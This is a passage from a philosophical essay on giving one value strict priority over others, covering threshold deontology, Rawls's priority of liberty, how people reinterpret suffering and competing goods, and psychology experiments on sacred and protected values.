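Many philosophers who believe in constraints say that people may violate them in such cases. Tyler Cook describes their view, threshold deontology, as holding that it is permissible to break a constraint when the consequences this would prevent are bad enough. This threshold concerns how much is at stake, whereas the earlier ones concerned how likely a violation was. A threshold deontologist might say that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five others, or even five hundred, but permissible if it saves more than a thousand.

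Moderate deontology gives a constraint a large but finite weight, and Huemer recommends handling risk by multiplying that weight by the probability of a violation. If killing an innocent person counts as heavily as a thousand deaths, a 3% chance of doing so counts as thirty. An act that carries this risk but saves forty people is then justified. Two such acts save eighty people and carry a combined weight of sixty, so doing both is also justified. Tenenbaum rejects the multiplication in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, and Jackson and Smith argued in 2016 that moderate forms of deontology also have trouble with risk.

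Larry Alexander has criticized such thresholds as arbitrary. It is hard to see why saving 1,001 people should justify a killing when saving 1,000 would not. A threshold deontologist can reply that the line is vague, like the line between a hill and a mountain, and that the two sides can differ even if the line is hard to locate. Absolutists who accept small risks need an equally arbitrary line between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities.

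Critics have also questioned whether threshold deontology is still deontology. One argument that Cook discusses is that someone who follows constraints in some cases and consequences in others is really a pluralist. That would not trouble a person worried about idolatry, because a threshold deontologist admits that other goods can sometimes override the constraint, even if she sets the threshold much too high and so overweights it.

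### Rawls's ordering

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended a different kind of strict priority, one among principles for a society's basic institutions. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst off. Under this ordering, a government may not restrict freedom of conscience to raise incomes, even those of the poorest.

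Rawls knew that such an ordering seems immoderate. He thought it could work only if the earlier principles had a limited scope and made definite demands that a society could meet, because otherwise the later ones would never apply. Equal liberty could come first because a society can satisfy it, but if the principle of utility came first, there would always be more utility to produce.

Rawls limited the priority of liberty in several ways. The priority covers a list of basic liberties, including freedom of speech, the right to vote and protection from arbitrary arrest, but not freedom of contract or a right to own factories. It applies only when a society is developed enough for people to exercise these liberties effectively. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might come before the liberties, at least to the extent that people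 need this to understand and use their rights.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the most influential criticism in *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973). Rawls had said that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty. Hart replied that liberties conflict with each other, and that comparing amounts of liberty can't settle these conflicts. We accept rules of debate that restrict when people may speak because they make discussion more useful, and that reason depends on a judgment about what free speech is for. People also restrict liberty to prevent harm, as libel laws do, and it isn't obvious that preventing harm always increases liberty.

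Hart also doubted that self-interest would lead people to choose the priority of liberty. Rawls argued for his principles by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Hart pointed out that some people might gladly give up political rights they rarely use for much greater prosperity under an authoritarian government. He suspected that Rawls was tacitly relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who values political activity too highly to exchange it for material comfort.

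Rawls conceded in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1982) that Hart had found two serious gaps in his earlier argument. Rawls had not adequately explained why people would give the liberties priority, or how to adjust them when they conflict. His new argument openly relied on a conception of citizens as having two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form and revise their own idea of a good life. The basic liberties matter because people need them to develop and exercise these powers, and a society should adjust conflicting liberties with that purpose in mind. Rawls also denied that liberty as such has any special priority.

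Rawls also changed the wording of his liberty principle in 1982. The 1971 version gave each person a right to the "most extensive" system of liberties compatible with the same system for everyone, and the new version changed this to a "fully adequate" scheme. The old wording suggested that liberty should be maximized, and a government can nearly always make liberties a little more secure by spending more on courts and legal aid. A society can achieve a fully adequate scheme, so the revised principle better fits his own condition for strict priority.

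The revision also helps with risk, although Huemer counts Rawls among the absolutists. A society has to provide fair trials, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no court ever convicts an innocent person. Rawls treated trials as an imperfect procedure that sometimes goes wrong even when everyone follows the rules. Someone still has to decide how much to spend on avoiding mistakes, and that money could have gone to the poor. Under Rawls's ordering, this trade-off remains as part of deciding what counts as adequate.

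### Dominant ends

Later in *A Theory of Justice*, in sections 83 and 84, Rawls attacks the idea that a rational person should have a dominant end, a single aim to which all others are subordinate. The idea attracts people, he says, because it would turn every decision into a question of how best to advance that aim. One of his examples is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who taught that the purpose of human life is to serve God. Loyola held that people should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only when it helps them serve that purpose.

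Rawls says that subordinating all our aims to one end doesn't violate any formal principle of rational choice, but "it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". He thinks human good is varied because people's aims are varied. He also doesn't think pleasure would make a better dominant end than any other. Pleasures differ in kind as well as in intensity and duration, so a hedonist has to balance them against one another, much as other people balance their aims.

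Rawls ranks principles strictly but calls it mad to rank aims strictly. This may seem inconsistent, but part of the explanation is that his principles are for institutions, and a just society leaves its citizens free to pursue many different things. The priority of liberty protects this variety, which a dominant end would destroy.

This answer is incomplete, because Rawls also accepts strict priority within a person's life. In section 86 he writes that people who want to act justly can't satisfy this desire if they balance it against their other desires, so they have to put justice first. He can still distinguish such people from Loyola, whose aim affected every choice he made. A commitment to justice rules out some ways of pursuing a career or a friendship but doesn't determine which career or friends to choose.

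So Rawls's two positions are consistent as long as he objects only to giving strict priority to an end that a person can always advance further, not to strict priority as such. He also has to accept that justice takes priority even when it requires someone to give up everything else she cares about. Susan Wolf, who denies that morality belongs at the top of a hierarchy of values, would not accept that.

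The doctor's aim of prolonging life is much more like a dominant end than like Rawls's liberty principle, because there is always another hour to try for. Her strict priority would be more defensible if she aimed instead to secure enough time for her patient to say goodbye to his family. Once he had that time, she could base her decisions on his comfort.

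## How suffering and competing goods are reinterpreted

The doctor has so far been honest with herself about how bad her patient's pain is. Many people in her position would find it easier to believe that the pain isn't really a loss. She could tell herself that he would thank her for the extra days, or that he is too drowsy to feel much. If she believed this, she would no longer see a conflict between comfort and length of life, and she wouldn't notice that she settles it the same way every time.

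Such beliefs make her choice easier to live with and harder to criticize, though it doesn't depend on them. A colleague who could once have asked her whether comfort should sometimes come first now has to convince her that her patient is losing anything at all.

### From a price to no price

The change can begin with a reasonable thought. A surgeon who recommends a painful operation makes an ordinary trade-off, because she thinks the pain is bad but the cure is worth it. Saying that the pain has a purpose adds little to this. But she is wrong if she concludes that the patient has therefore lost nothing, because the pain is still a loss even when the cure justifies it. If she stops counting pain as a loss, she has no reason to look for a gentler operation, and she will dismiss the next patient's pain too.

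People may reach this conclusion by expecting a future good to repay the suffering, or by regarding it as a test or purification that benefits the sufferer. They may also think the sufferer deserves it, or that it is slight or even unreal. People who hold these views deny different things. Those who expect repayment still admit that the suffering was bad when it happened, while those who call it deserved may admit how much it hurts and deny only that anyone should mind.

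### Suffering that the future will repay

Revolutionaries have often excused killing by saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin answered them in his 1988 essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, which Maden (2023) discusses in *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*. Berlin wrote that the eggs are broken, "and the habit of breaking them grows", but the omelette remains invisible. People have certainly died for an ideal we can't be sure of. He also thought that every generation's solutions create new problems, so a perfect society would never arrive. Its builders would therefore never reach a day when they had to admit that the promise had failed.

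A utopian could reply that even a small chance of happiness for everyone, forever, is worth a great sacrifice. The same reasoning would make a doctor withhold a painkiller because of a one-in-a-billion risk. It also supports rival utopias equally well, since each can promise an enormous good.

Berlin was commenting on *From the Other Shore*, by the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen. Herzen asked whether his contemporaries wanted to condemn living people to be caryatids, carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on someday. He also compared these living people to galley slaves, knee-deep in mud, dragging a barge with "progress in the future" on its flag. He wrote that an infinitely remote goal is "only a deception" and that a goal has to be closer, such as the laborer's wage or pleasure in the work itself.

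This leaves room for working for posterity. People who dig a city's sewers may earn a wage now and give their neighbors clean water within a few years. Herzen objects to people working for nothing in return toward a good that never comes. Berlin likewise accepted that sacrifices for short-term goals, and even coercion, may be justified when people's situation is desperate enough.

Ivan Karamazov, in Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), makes a more radical objection, because he is willing to assume the harmony will come. He tells his brother Alyosha about a general who had his dogs tear an eight-year-old serf boy to pieces in front of his mother because the boy had hurt a hound's paw. Ivan allows that at the end of time the mother may embrace the general and everyone may understand why it had to happen. He still refuses to take part in that harmony, and says he respectfully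 returns his ticket to it.

Ivan also considers other ways of making sense of the boy's death. He allows that adults may share in one another's guilt, but refuses to extend this to children. Sending the general to hell would not undo what he did. The mother may forgive the general for her own suffering, but she has no right to forgive him for her son's. Ivan then asks whether Alyosha would agree to make everyone happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha, a novice in a monastery, says he would not.

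As a rule for conduct, Ivan's refusal is itself absolute, and he would have to say how it applies to undertakings that only risk a child's life. But his argument also supports the more modest conclusion that later happiness doesn't undo what the boy suffered. Someone could accept this and still believe that terrible sacrifices are sometimes right, but she couldn't say that they did no harm. A believer may add that God will compensate the boy himself. That answers the complaint that only other people benefit, but compensating someone for an injury, as courts do, doesn't make the injury acceptable.

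### Tests, punishments and small pains

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people can bear a great deal of suffering, and even seek it out, if they know what it is for. In the last section of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he uses this to explain the appeal of the ascetic ideal, a life of poverty, chastity and self-denial. Under this ideal, he says, people learned to see their suffering as the result of their own guilt, which gave it a meaning. They suffered more because they now blamed themselves as well, but they preferred this to suffering without a meaning, which they could not endure.

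Nietzsche's psychological history has little evidence behind it, but it suggests why an interpretation can attract the people it hurts. A patient who believes he is ill because he sinned at least has an explanation, and perhaps something he can do about it.

Observers have a different motive for believing that sufferers are guilty. As Liu, Wojcik and Ditto explain in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, the psychologist Melvin Lerner traced victim blaming to a wish to live in a just world, where people get what they deserve. In a 1966 experiment, he and Carolyn Simmons had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks. The students thought less of her if they expected her suffering to continue than if they had been able to help her. Nietzsche's sufferers get some comfort from believing they are guilty, but in Lerner's account the belief comforts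 only the observers.

The claim that suffering is a test is harder to refute. If the sufferer endures it, he is said to have passed, and if he breaks down, his faith or character is judged weak. Neither result leads anyone to ask whether he should have suffered. Hardship does sometimes make people braver or more patient, so the claim isn't always an excuse. But the doctor's patient has only days to live, so if she said the pain was bringing out his courage, she would have to explain what use it would be to him.

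Others can usually check a claim that someone's suffering is slight. A doctor may be right that her patient is too drowsy to feel much, and a nurse who sits with him could tell her if she is wrong. But nobody can check the claim that pain doesn't affect what really matters about a person. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin describes how ascetics and Stoics retreat to an "inner citadel", where they no longer care about anything a tyrant could take from them. He compares this to cutting off a wounded leg and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. A prisoner who does this for himself may deserve admiration, but a jailer who says that a wise man wouldn't mind prison is using the same idea to deny that he has harmed anyone.

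### New names for competing goods

People can also change how they see the goods they give up. The doctor might come to value comfort only as a means to a longer life, much as Ignatius of Loyola valued health only as a means of serving God. She would then be denying that comfort has any value in itself, which goes further than subordinating it.

A competing good can also look like a temptation. Kierkegaard writes in *Fear and Trembling* that a temptation would usually keep a person from doing his duty, but that Abraham is tempted by the ethical itself, since his duty to Isaac would keep him from doing God's will. Someone who sees a good this way may go beyond ignoring it and treat its appeal as a reason to act against it. If the doctor thought of pity as a weakness, then the more her patient's groans moved her, the prouder she would be of resisting them.

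Berlin's main example is freedom, which people redefine until it agrees with the value they favor. He begins with the ordinary wish to be one's own master. A person can be a slave to his passions as well as to other people, so it seems natural to speak of a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey. Philosophers then identify the higher self with reason, or with what someone would want at his best. Others go further and identify it with something larger than the individual, such as a church, a nation or a state. When the state forces a citizen to obey, it can claim to be carrying out his own true will.

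Berlin accepts that it is sometimes right to coerce people for the sake of justice or public health, which they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. A health officer who quarantines a traveler can say that he knows better than she does what is good for her and still admit that he is restricting her freedom. He would be mistaken to claim that she has actually chosen the quarantine because she would choose it if she were wiser. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation". Someone who reasons this way can ignore, bully and even torture people on behalf of their "real" selves, and insist that they are freer than before.

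On this view the person has lost no freedom, which is a stronger claim than that order or justice outweighs freedom. Berlin points out that someone can in this way identify freedom with whatever he takes to be the true goal of man, whether happiness, duty, wisdom or a just society.

Talk of two selves can be legitimate. A smoker who wants to quit may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes and refuse to give them back. When she later demands them, the friend can reasonably say she doesn't really want them. But the friend is relying on the smoker's own earlier request, whereas the "real" self in Berlin's example may want things the person has never wanted. Berlin adds that people could twist the idea of freedom as noninterference in the same way, although he thinks the idea of freedom as self-mastery has historically been easier to twist.

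### Charles Freeman's three predictions

In one nineteenth-century case, a person kept reinterpreting a loss as the evidence changed. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells the case from an 1880 case history in the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* and uses it to develop a theory of fanaticism.

Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier, lived with his wife and two daughters in a small Massachusetts village. In the late 1870s, a sermon convinced him that nobody lived up to the religion they professed. He began to receive what he took to be communications from God, which he said he could neither bring on nor prevent. On April 29, his wife read him a paper about Abraham and Isaac and asked if he could make so great a sacrifice. Within a day, he decided that God wanted him to sacrifice someone in his family.

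The following night, he woke believing that God had asked him to kill one of his daughters. His wife tried to dissuade him, but he assured her that God only wanted to test his faith and would not let it happen. In the child's room, he held up a knife for a long time so that God could intervene, and when nothing stopped him, he killed the girl.

Almost immediately, Freeman had a revelation that she would be alive again by morning. When she was still dead in the morning, he had another revelation, that she would rise on the third day. He invited about twenty fellow Adventists to the house, showed them her body and, according to the case history, convinced them. The constable arrested the couple the next day. Freeman's wife sat darning stockings, certain that the resurrection would fully justify the killing. When the third day passed, Freeman was not troubled. He said "day" was meant in its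 scriptural sense, and he didn't know how long such a day was.

Freeman had made three testable predictions, and all of them failed. He replaced each one with a later prediction, ending with a resurrection that had no date, rather than take any failure as evidence that his revelations were false. The couple had expected the child's return to justify her death, but when she didn't return, Freeman remained just as sure that he had been right.

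As Katsafanas notes, Freeman's point about the word "day" is not foolish in itself, because the meaning of such words in the Bible is often uncertain. But Freeman raised it only after the third day had passed. If he didn't know how long a day was, he had no grounds for telling his visitors when she would rise.

Physicians at the time regarded his fanaticism as a mental disorder, and a modern reader may well suspect psychosis, so the case provides little evidence of how often devotion leads people to reason like this. Illness is a harder explanation to apply to the visitors, who saw a dead child and accepted a reason not to regard her as lost. Nothing in the account suggests that they had revelations of their own.

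### Moral judgments and beliefs about costs

Psychologists have looked for milder versions of this in ordinary people. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) tested whether people adjust their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of whether it is right in itself. One study used a dilemma in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path. Compared with people who found pushing him acceptable, those who thought it was inherently wrong also thought it was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would feel more pain.

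Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports a larger study of 1,567 visitors to a psychology website. They rated on a seven-point scale how wrong capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, stem cell research and condom promotion in sex education were, and whether each would be wrong even if it worked. The more wrong they thought a practice was regardless of results, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it. People who thought that teaching about condoms was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease tended to doubt that condoms prevented them.

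A correlation like this might only show that people judge policies by their results, so the experiment on capital punishment matters most, as Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto explain in *What is right is right* (2018). Participants gave their views before and after reading an essay for or against the death penalty. The essays discussed only whether it was right or wrong in itself and never mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions. Readers of the essay against it came to think that it was more immoral, prevented less crime and killed more innocent people. Readers of the essay in favor moved the opposite way on both its morality and its effects.

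The experiment shows that moral arguments can change factual beliefs, but it doesn't show how. Some readers may have wanted the facts to support their new opinion. Others may have assumed that an author who was right about morality was probably right about deterrence too, or may have wanted to give consistent answers. In a commentary on the paper, the Cultural Cognition Project notes that the link between moral and factual beliefs was modestly stronger among conservatives but appeared across the political spectrum.

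Baron (2009), in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, studied the related tendency to bring every argument into line with a favored conclusion, which the political scientist Robert Jervis had called "belief overkill" in 1976. In Jervis's example, people who wanted to ban nuclear tests believed that testing was a serious danger to health, would do little to improve weapons and increased international tension. Their opponents usually disagreed on all three points, although the medical risk of a test has nothing to do with its military usefulness.

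Baron showed 171 people 36 pairs of imaginary candidates. In each pair, one candidate was conservative on a moral issue, such as abortion, and liberal on another issue, such as taxes, while the other candidate held the opposite positions. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which one each issue favored. To measure overkill, Baron used a person's judgments of one issue in other pairs to predict their judgment of the issue paired with it, so that the measure didn't rely on two answers given in a row.

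He found small effects. On a five-point scale, each additional point in favor of a candidate on the moral issue moved the judgment of the other issue by about 0.09 points in the same direction. The other issue's effect on the moral one was only about 0.01 and was borderline statistically significant. In less than 6% of judgments, a position that usually counted against a candidate counted in their favor, or vice versa. But when people strongly favored a candidate, 83% of these reversals helped that candidate.

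On average, people said the two issues favored different candidates in only a third of the pairs, though some said so every time and others never did. Reporting few conflicts isn't always overkill, since someone with conservative views on abortion and liberal views on taxes had no conflict to report. But people who reported fewer conflicts did show more overkill, once Baron controlled for how fast they answered. So some people can vote for a candidate they think is wrong about taxes, while others seem to need her to be right about everything.

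Later work gives mixed support to the idea that values change factual beliefs. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,863 Americans. The main comparison was between 375 people who answered only factual questions on six topics and 385 who first answered moral questions on the same topics. For example, the second group said whether it was wrong to eat animals before estimating how likely it was that animals feel less pain than humans. The moral questions did not significantly change factual beliefs overall. They did widen the gap in beliefs between left and right by about three quarters, but the researchers had not specified that analysis in advance.

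The experiment was a weak test, because it only reminded people of values they already held. Loyalty to a political side explains the result as well as devotion to a value does, since people moved toward the beliefs common on their own side. Giving them a financial reason to change their beliefs had no effect.

Strong moral feeling may also make people overconfident. A University of Chicago dissertation (Cao, 2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in factual judgments without making them more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with their moralized beliefs.

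Some people may not regard this as a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reports three studies which found that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence doesn't support, such as the belief that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. If the doctor felt she owed it to her patient to believe he wasn't suffering, she might not be embarrassed to learn that the belief was convenient.

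These studies show that people who hold many values still tend to play down conflicts among them, though usually only slightly. None of the studies identified people who had made an idol of a value. Someone who can't let one value give way to others would plausibly play down conflicts more, but this is a guess.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for a set of habits that let people do harm without blaming themselves. People may justify the harm by a worthy cause, describe it in euphemisms or compare it with something worse. They may shift responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They may also play down the consequences, blame the victims or think of them as less than human.

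Several of these mechanisms resemble the readings of suffering already described, but Bandura's theory also covers people who act only for themselves, such as an embezzler who morally disengages by saying that the bank won't miss the money. The theory is mainly about a person's own conduct, whereas Lerner's students disparaged a woman they had not harmed.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let students choose the strength of what they wrongly believed were electric shocks for groups that made poor decisions. The students chose stronger shocks for groups they had overheard someone describe in degrading terms. Here the description came before the shocks, so it presumably helped make them stronger.

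The evidence from real institutions is less clear about cause and effect. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo reported in 2005 that members of execution teams in American prisons showed more moral disengagement than guards who took no part. Staff who comforted the families of prisoners and victims showed the least. Disengagement may have enabled the executioners to do the work, or they may have developed it afterwards to live with what they had done. Some may also have believed all along that the death penalty was just, which would be a moral opinion rather than disengagement.

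### When suffering does have a purpose

Hopeful views of suffering aren't always evasions, because much suffering serves a purpose that justifies it. Chemotherapy makes patients sick and cures some of them. A hunger striker may decide that a cause is worth his health. Someone with an illness she can't escape may suffer less if she finds meaning in it, and it would be cruel to argue her out of that belief.

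People who see suffering as justified for the sake of some good still want less of it. An oncologist who thinks chemotherapy is worth the nausea still prescribes something for it, and would gladly switch to an equally effective drug that didn't cause any. If she thought nausea purified her patients, she would have a reason to leave it untreated. Checking whether someone wants less suffering doesn't identify the original doctor, though, because he relieves pain whenever doing so takes no time.

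It also helps to ask who bears the burden. An ascetic who fasts goes hungry himself, while Freeman's daughter died for her father's faith. Parents who agree to an operation on their baby also impose pain on someone else, but they are often right to do so because the baby stands to gain. Herzen's galley slaves gain nothing. A healthy traveler in quarantine may gain nothing either, so burdening one person for the benefit of others isn't always wrong. But it requires better evidence that the benefit is real and that there is no gentler way to achieve it.

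Actual consent is another useful check. Saying that someone would agree if he were wiser isn't enough, because an official could claim that the person's "real" self, in Berlin's sense, agrees to anything the official wants. A doctor whose patient can't speak has to guess what he would have wanted, but she can base her guess on evidence about him. The family in the original example might know whether he hated hospitals or hoped to see a grandchild born. If the doctor says that any patient would want more time, she isn't considering what this one would want. Even actual consent doesn't prove that a sacrifice makes sense, since Hartmann's self-torturing altruist consents freely.

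Finally, someone can ask whether she would accept the same interpretation if it served a different value. A doctor might dismiss her patient's pain by saying that a wise person doesn't mind it. Her colleague, who idolizes comfort, might sedate a patient so deeply that he can't say goodbye to his children, and explain that the patient has lost nothing because a wise person doesn't cling to life. The doctor would surely object that he has lost something important. If so, she can't use the same reasoning to dismiss her own patient's pain.

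People often fail this kind of check. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred others. In one version, the man was Black and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was white and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the white man, and when the man was Black, they were more likely to say that killing is never justified. Conservatives were more consistent here, but in another study they were more forgiving of civilian deaths caused by American forces than of those caused by Iraqi forces.

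The comparison is fair only if the evidence is equally good on both sides. A patient who accepts chemotherapy but refuses a quack's equally painful cure isn't applying a double standard, because trials support only the chemotherapy. A consistent devotee could also pass this test by replying that only her own value is important enough to make suffering count for nothing. She would then have to defend ranking it so high, which she could avoid while she claimed that nobody was losing anything.

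## Experiments on values that people refuse to trade

Many people say that no benefit could justify giving up a certain good, such as a human life, an ancient forest or a holy city. If they mean this literally, they rank that good as strictly as the doctor ranks length of life. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested such statements by telling participants about people who trade these goods away, asking them for exceptions, and proposing deals that include money. The participants' anger seems real, but their refusals are often less absolute than they sound.

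### Sacred and protected values

In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca use that term for values that resist trade-offs with others, particularly economic ones. Researchers usually identify them by asking whether an action, such as cutting down every tree in an old-growth forest, would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. If a person says no, the value at stake counts as protected.

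Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, prefer the term "sacred values" for values that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing them with ordinary goods or exchanging them. (Katsafanas also uses the term, for values that differ from ordinary ones in more than weight.) A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary or "secular" one, as when someone sells a vote. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when two children need the only available liver. Routine trade-offs, such as paying for groceries, involve only secular values.

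The doctor compares days with comfort all the time and always reaches the same answer, so length of life isn't sacred to her in this sense unless the comparison itself offends her. Such comparisons do offend many people. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people asked to put a price on their children find the question immoral as well as confusing. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to relationships that require us to refuse such comparisons. A father who calculates a price for his daughter has failed as a father, even if the price is enormous, so his refusal to calculate is poor evidence of how much he would give up for her.

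A refusal may also express a rule about what one may do. Baron and Spranca think protected values come from such rules, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) give the example of people who protect forests and say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if their purchase would make no difference to any forest. Someone who simply ranked forests above everything else would have no reason to avoid the shares. These people seem closer to Robert Nozick, who held that rights constrain each person's actions, than to the doctor. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in a paper also called *Protected Values*, gave people environmental scenarios and found that protected values went with a sense of duty to act more often than with a prohibition on acting.

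### A hospital director hesitates

Tetlock and colleagues first studied 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and could classify 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying a house, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo, including the sale of votes, organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the taboo transactions averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either kind, while socialists objected even to some of the routine ones. So whether a trade-off is taboo depends on a person's view of what money should be able to buy.

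The researchers also asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 5.6 out of 7 for those who had just read the list of taboo transactions and about 4.4 for those who had not. The researchers call this moral cleansing, and suggest that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel contaminated. They acknowledge that the list may instead have made such proposals look like a real political threat. They measured only what students said they would do.

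In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on things like better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and another boy. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he found the choice very difficult and thought about it for a long time.

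People were angrier if Robert chose between the two boys quickly (4.37) than if he took his time (3.18), but they were angrier if he hesitated over choosing between Johnny and the money. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. Even when he saved Johnny, outrage averaged 3.43 if he had hesitated and 1.51 if he had not.

This is good evidence that people judge others for considering a trade-off, whatever they choose, but weaker evidence that people give life unlimited weight. Someone who thought a child's life was worth $20 million would also find Robert's choice easy, and might wonder about the priorities of a man who agonized over it. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that a community's members may actually make trade-offs that the community says it refuses.

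The taboo version is also less clearly taboo than it looks, since better equipment and talented doctors save lives too. A participant who thought of the patients the money might save could reasonably have seen the choice as tragic and admired Robert for making it slowly.

### Asking for exceptions

Governments sometimes survey people about what a forest is worth to them, to compare it with other uses of public money. Baron and Leshner point out that if one respondent gives the forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments, each with between 46 and 63 people, to see whether people would stand by their refusals to trade such values.

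In the first, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as buying clothes made by young children or dumping a factory's trash in a river. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could make the action acceptable. When she asked them to try to think of such a benefit, they succeeded for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals.

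In a later experiment, some participants had to look for exceptions on half of the questions. Their absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those questions and stayed at about 46% on the rest. Looking for exceptions therefore changed some people's minds about the question at hand, but it doesn't seem to have made them doubt absolute statements in general. The instructions also hinted that exceptions might exist, so some people may have changed their answers to please the researchers. Still, in 16 cases, a participant allowed an exception and then repeated that no benefit could ever be great enough.

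The kind of exception matters more than Baron and Leshner's totals suggest. Of the 17 refusals that people withdrew, nine followed exceptions in which they gave up some of a good to save more of the same good, such as letting two species die out to save twenty. Someone who gave species lexical priority over everything else would accept that exchange. Accepting it shows that she has no absolute rule against causing an extinction, but not that she would cause one for the sake of a different good. Only six withdrawals followed an exception in which people gave up one good for another, such as sacrificing a species to save human lives.

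Baron and Leshner also tested whether people would accept small risks to the values they protected. They asked 49 people to imagine deciding whether to let farmers grow a new genetically engineered wheat, which might cause allergic reactions or extinctions. Some participants said they would accept the wheat only if there was no chance of a given harm, or not even then. Yet for those harms, they still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and about 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. In a final experiment with 52 people, the amount of harm mattered as well as its probability.

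These people accept some chance of harm, so they don't hold the version of strict priority that would keep a friend from driving to the pharmacy. But they may still hold to strict priority once the risk passes some threshold. The averages fall gradually as the risk rises, which could mean that each person weighs harm against benefit, or that different people have different thresholds. Baron and Leshner consider a similar possibility, that people treat very small probabilities as zero.

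Other experiments suggest that the way people are asked affects how absolute their values seem. Earlier studies had found that people with protected values cared less than others about quantity, and often said that destroying a large forest was no worse than destroying a small one. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, got the same result with one measure of preferences, but with another, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than others. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how they rated a harmful decision when they saw it alone. When they saw two options together, the total harm affected their ratings, and it no longer mattered whether someone did the harm or merely allowed it.

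Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits many of their participants. Most were students answering questions about tuna and wheat for a few dollars, and few had much to lose by changing their minds.

### Offers that made people angrier

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected compromise however much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of settlers on giving up land, 54% of students on both Jerusalem and the refugees'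 right of return, and over 80% of refugees on the right of return.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to react to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version of one deal for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and there would be two states. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, there was no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so this concession was meant to change nothing in practice.

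The money made the deal more acceptable to participants who weren't absolutists, but absolutists reacted to it with more anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. The pattern was the same among settlers, students and refugees. It also appeared when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, so the mention of money can't fully explain it.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect, reducing anger or disgust among absolutists in all three groups. Among refugees, it roughly halved the odds that they said they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Its effect on support for violence was clear among refugees but only borderline among settlers. Absolutists who read about a concession weren't noticeably more confident that the deal would succeed, which makes it less likely that they simply saw it as a better bargain.

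Strict priority doesn't predict either result. If a settler gave land strict priority over money, an extra billion dollars would make no difference to him or be mildly welcome, but it wouldn't make the deal worse. His anger makes more sense if he took the offer as an insult because it implied that his commitment was for sale. An apology or a concession from the other side instead acknowledges that he is giving up something precious. If so, part of what he refuses to trade is his people's dignity, and an observer who thought he cared only about land would have misunderstood his ranking.

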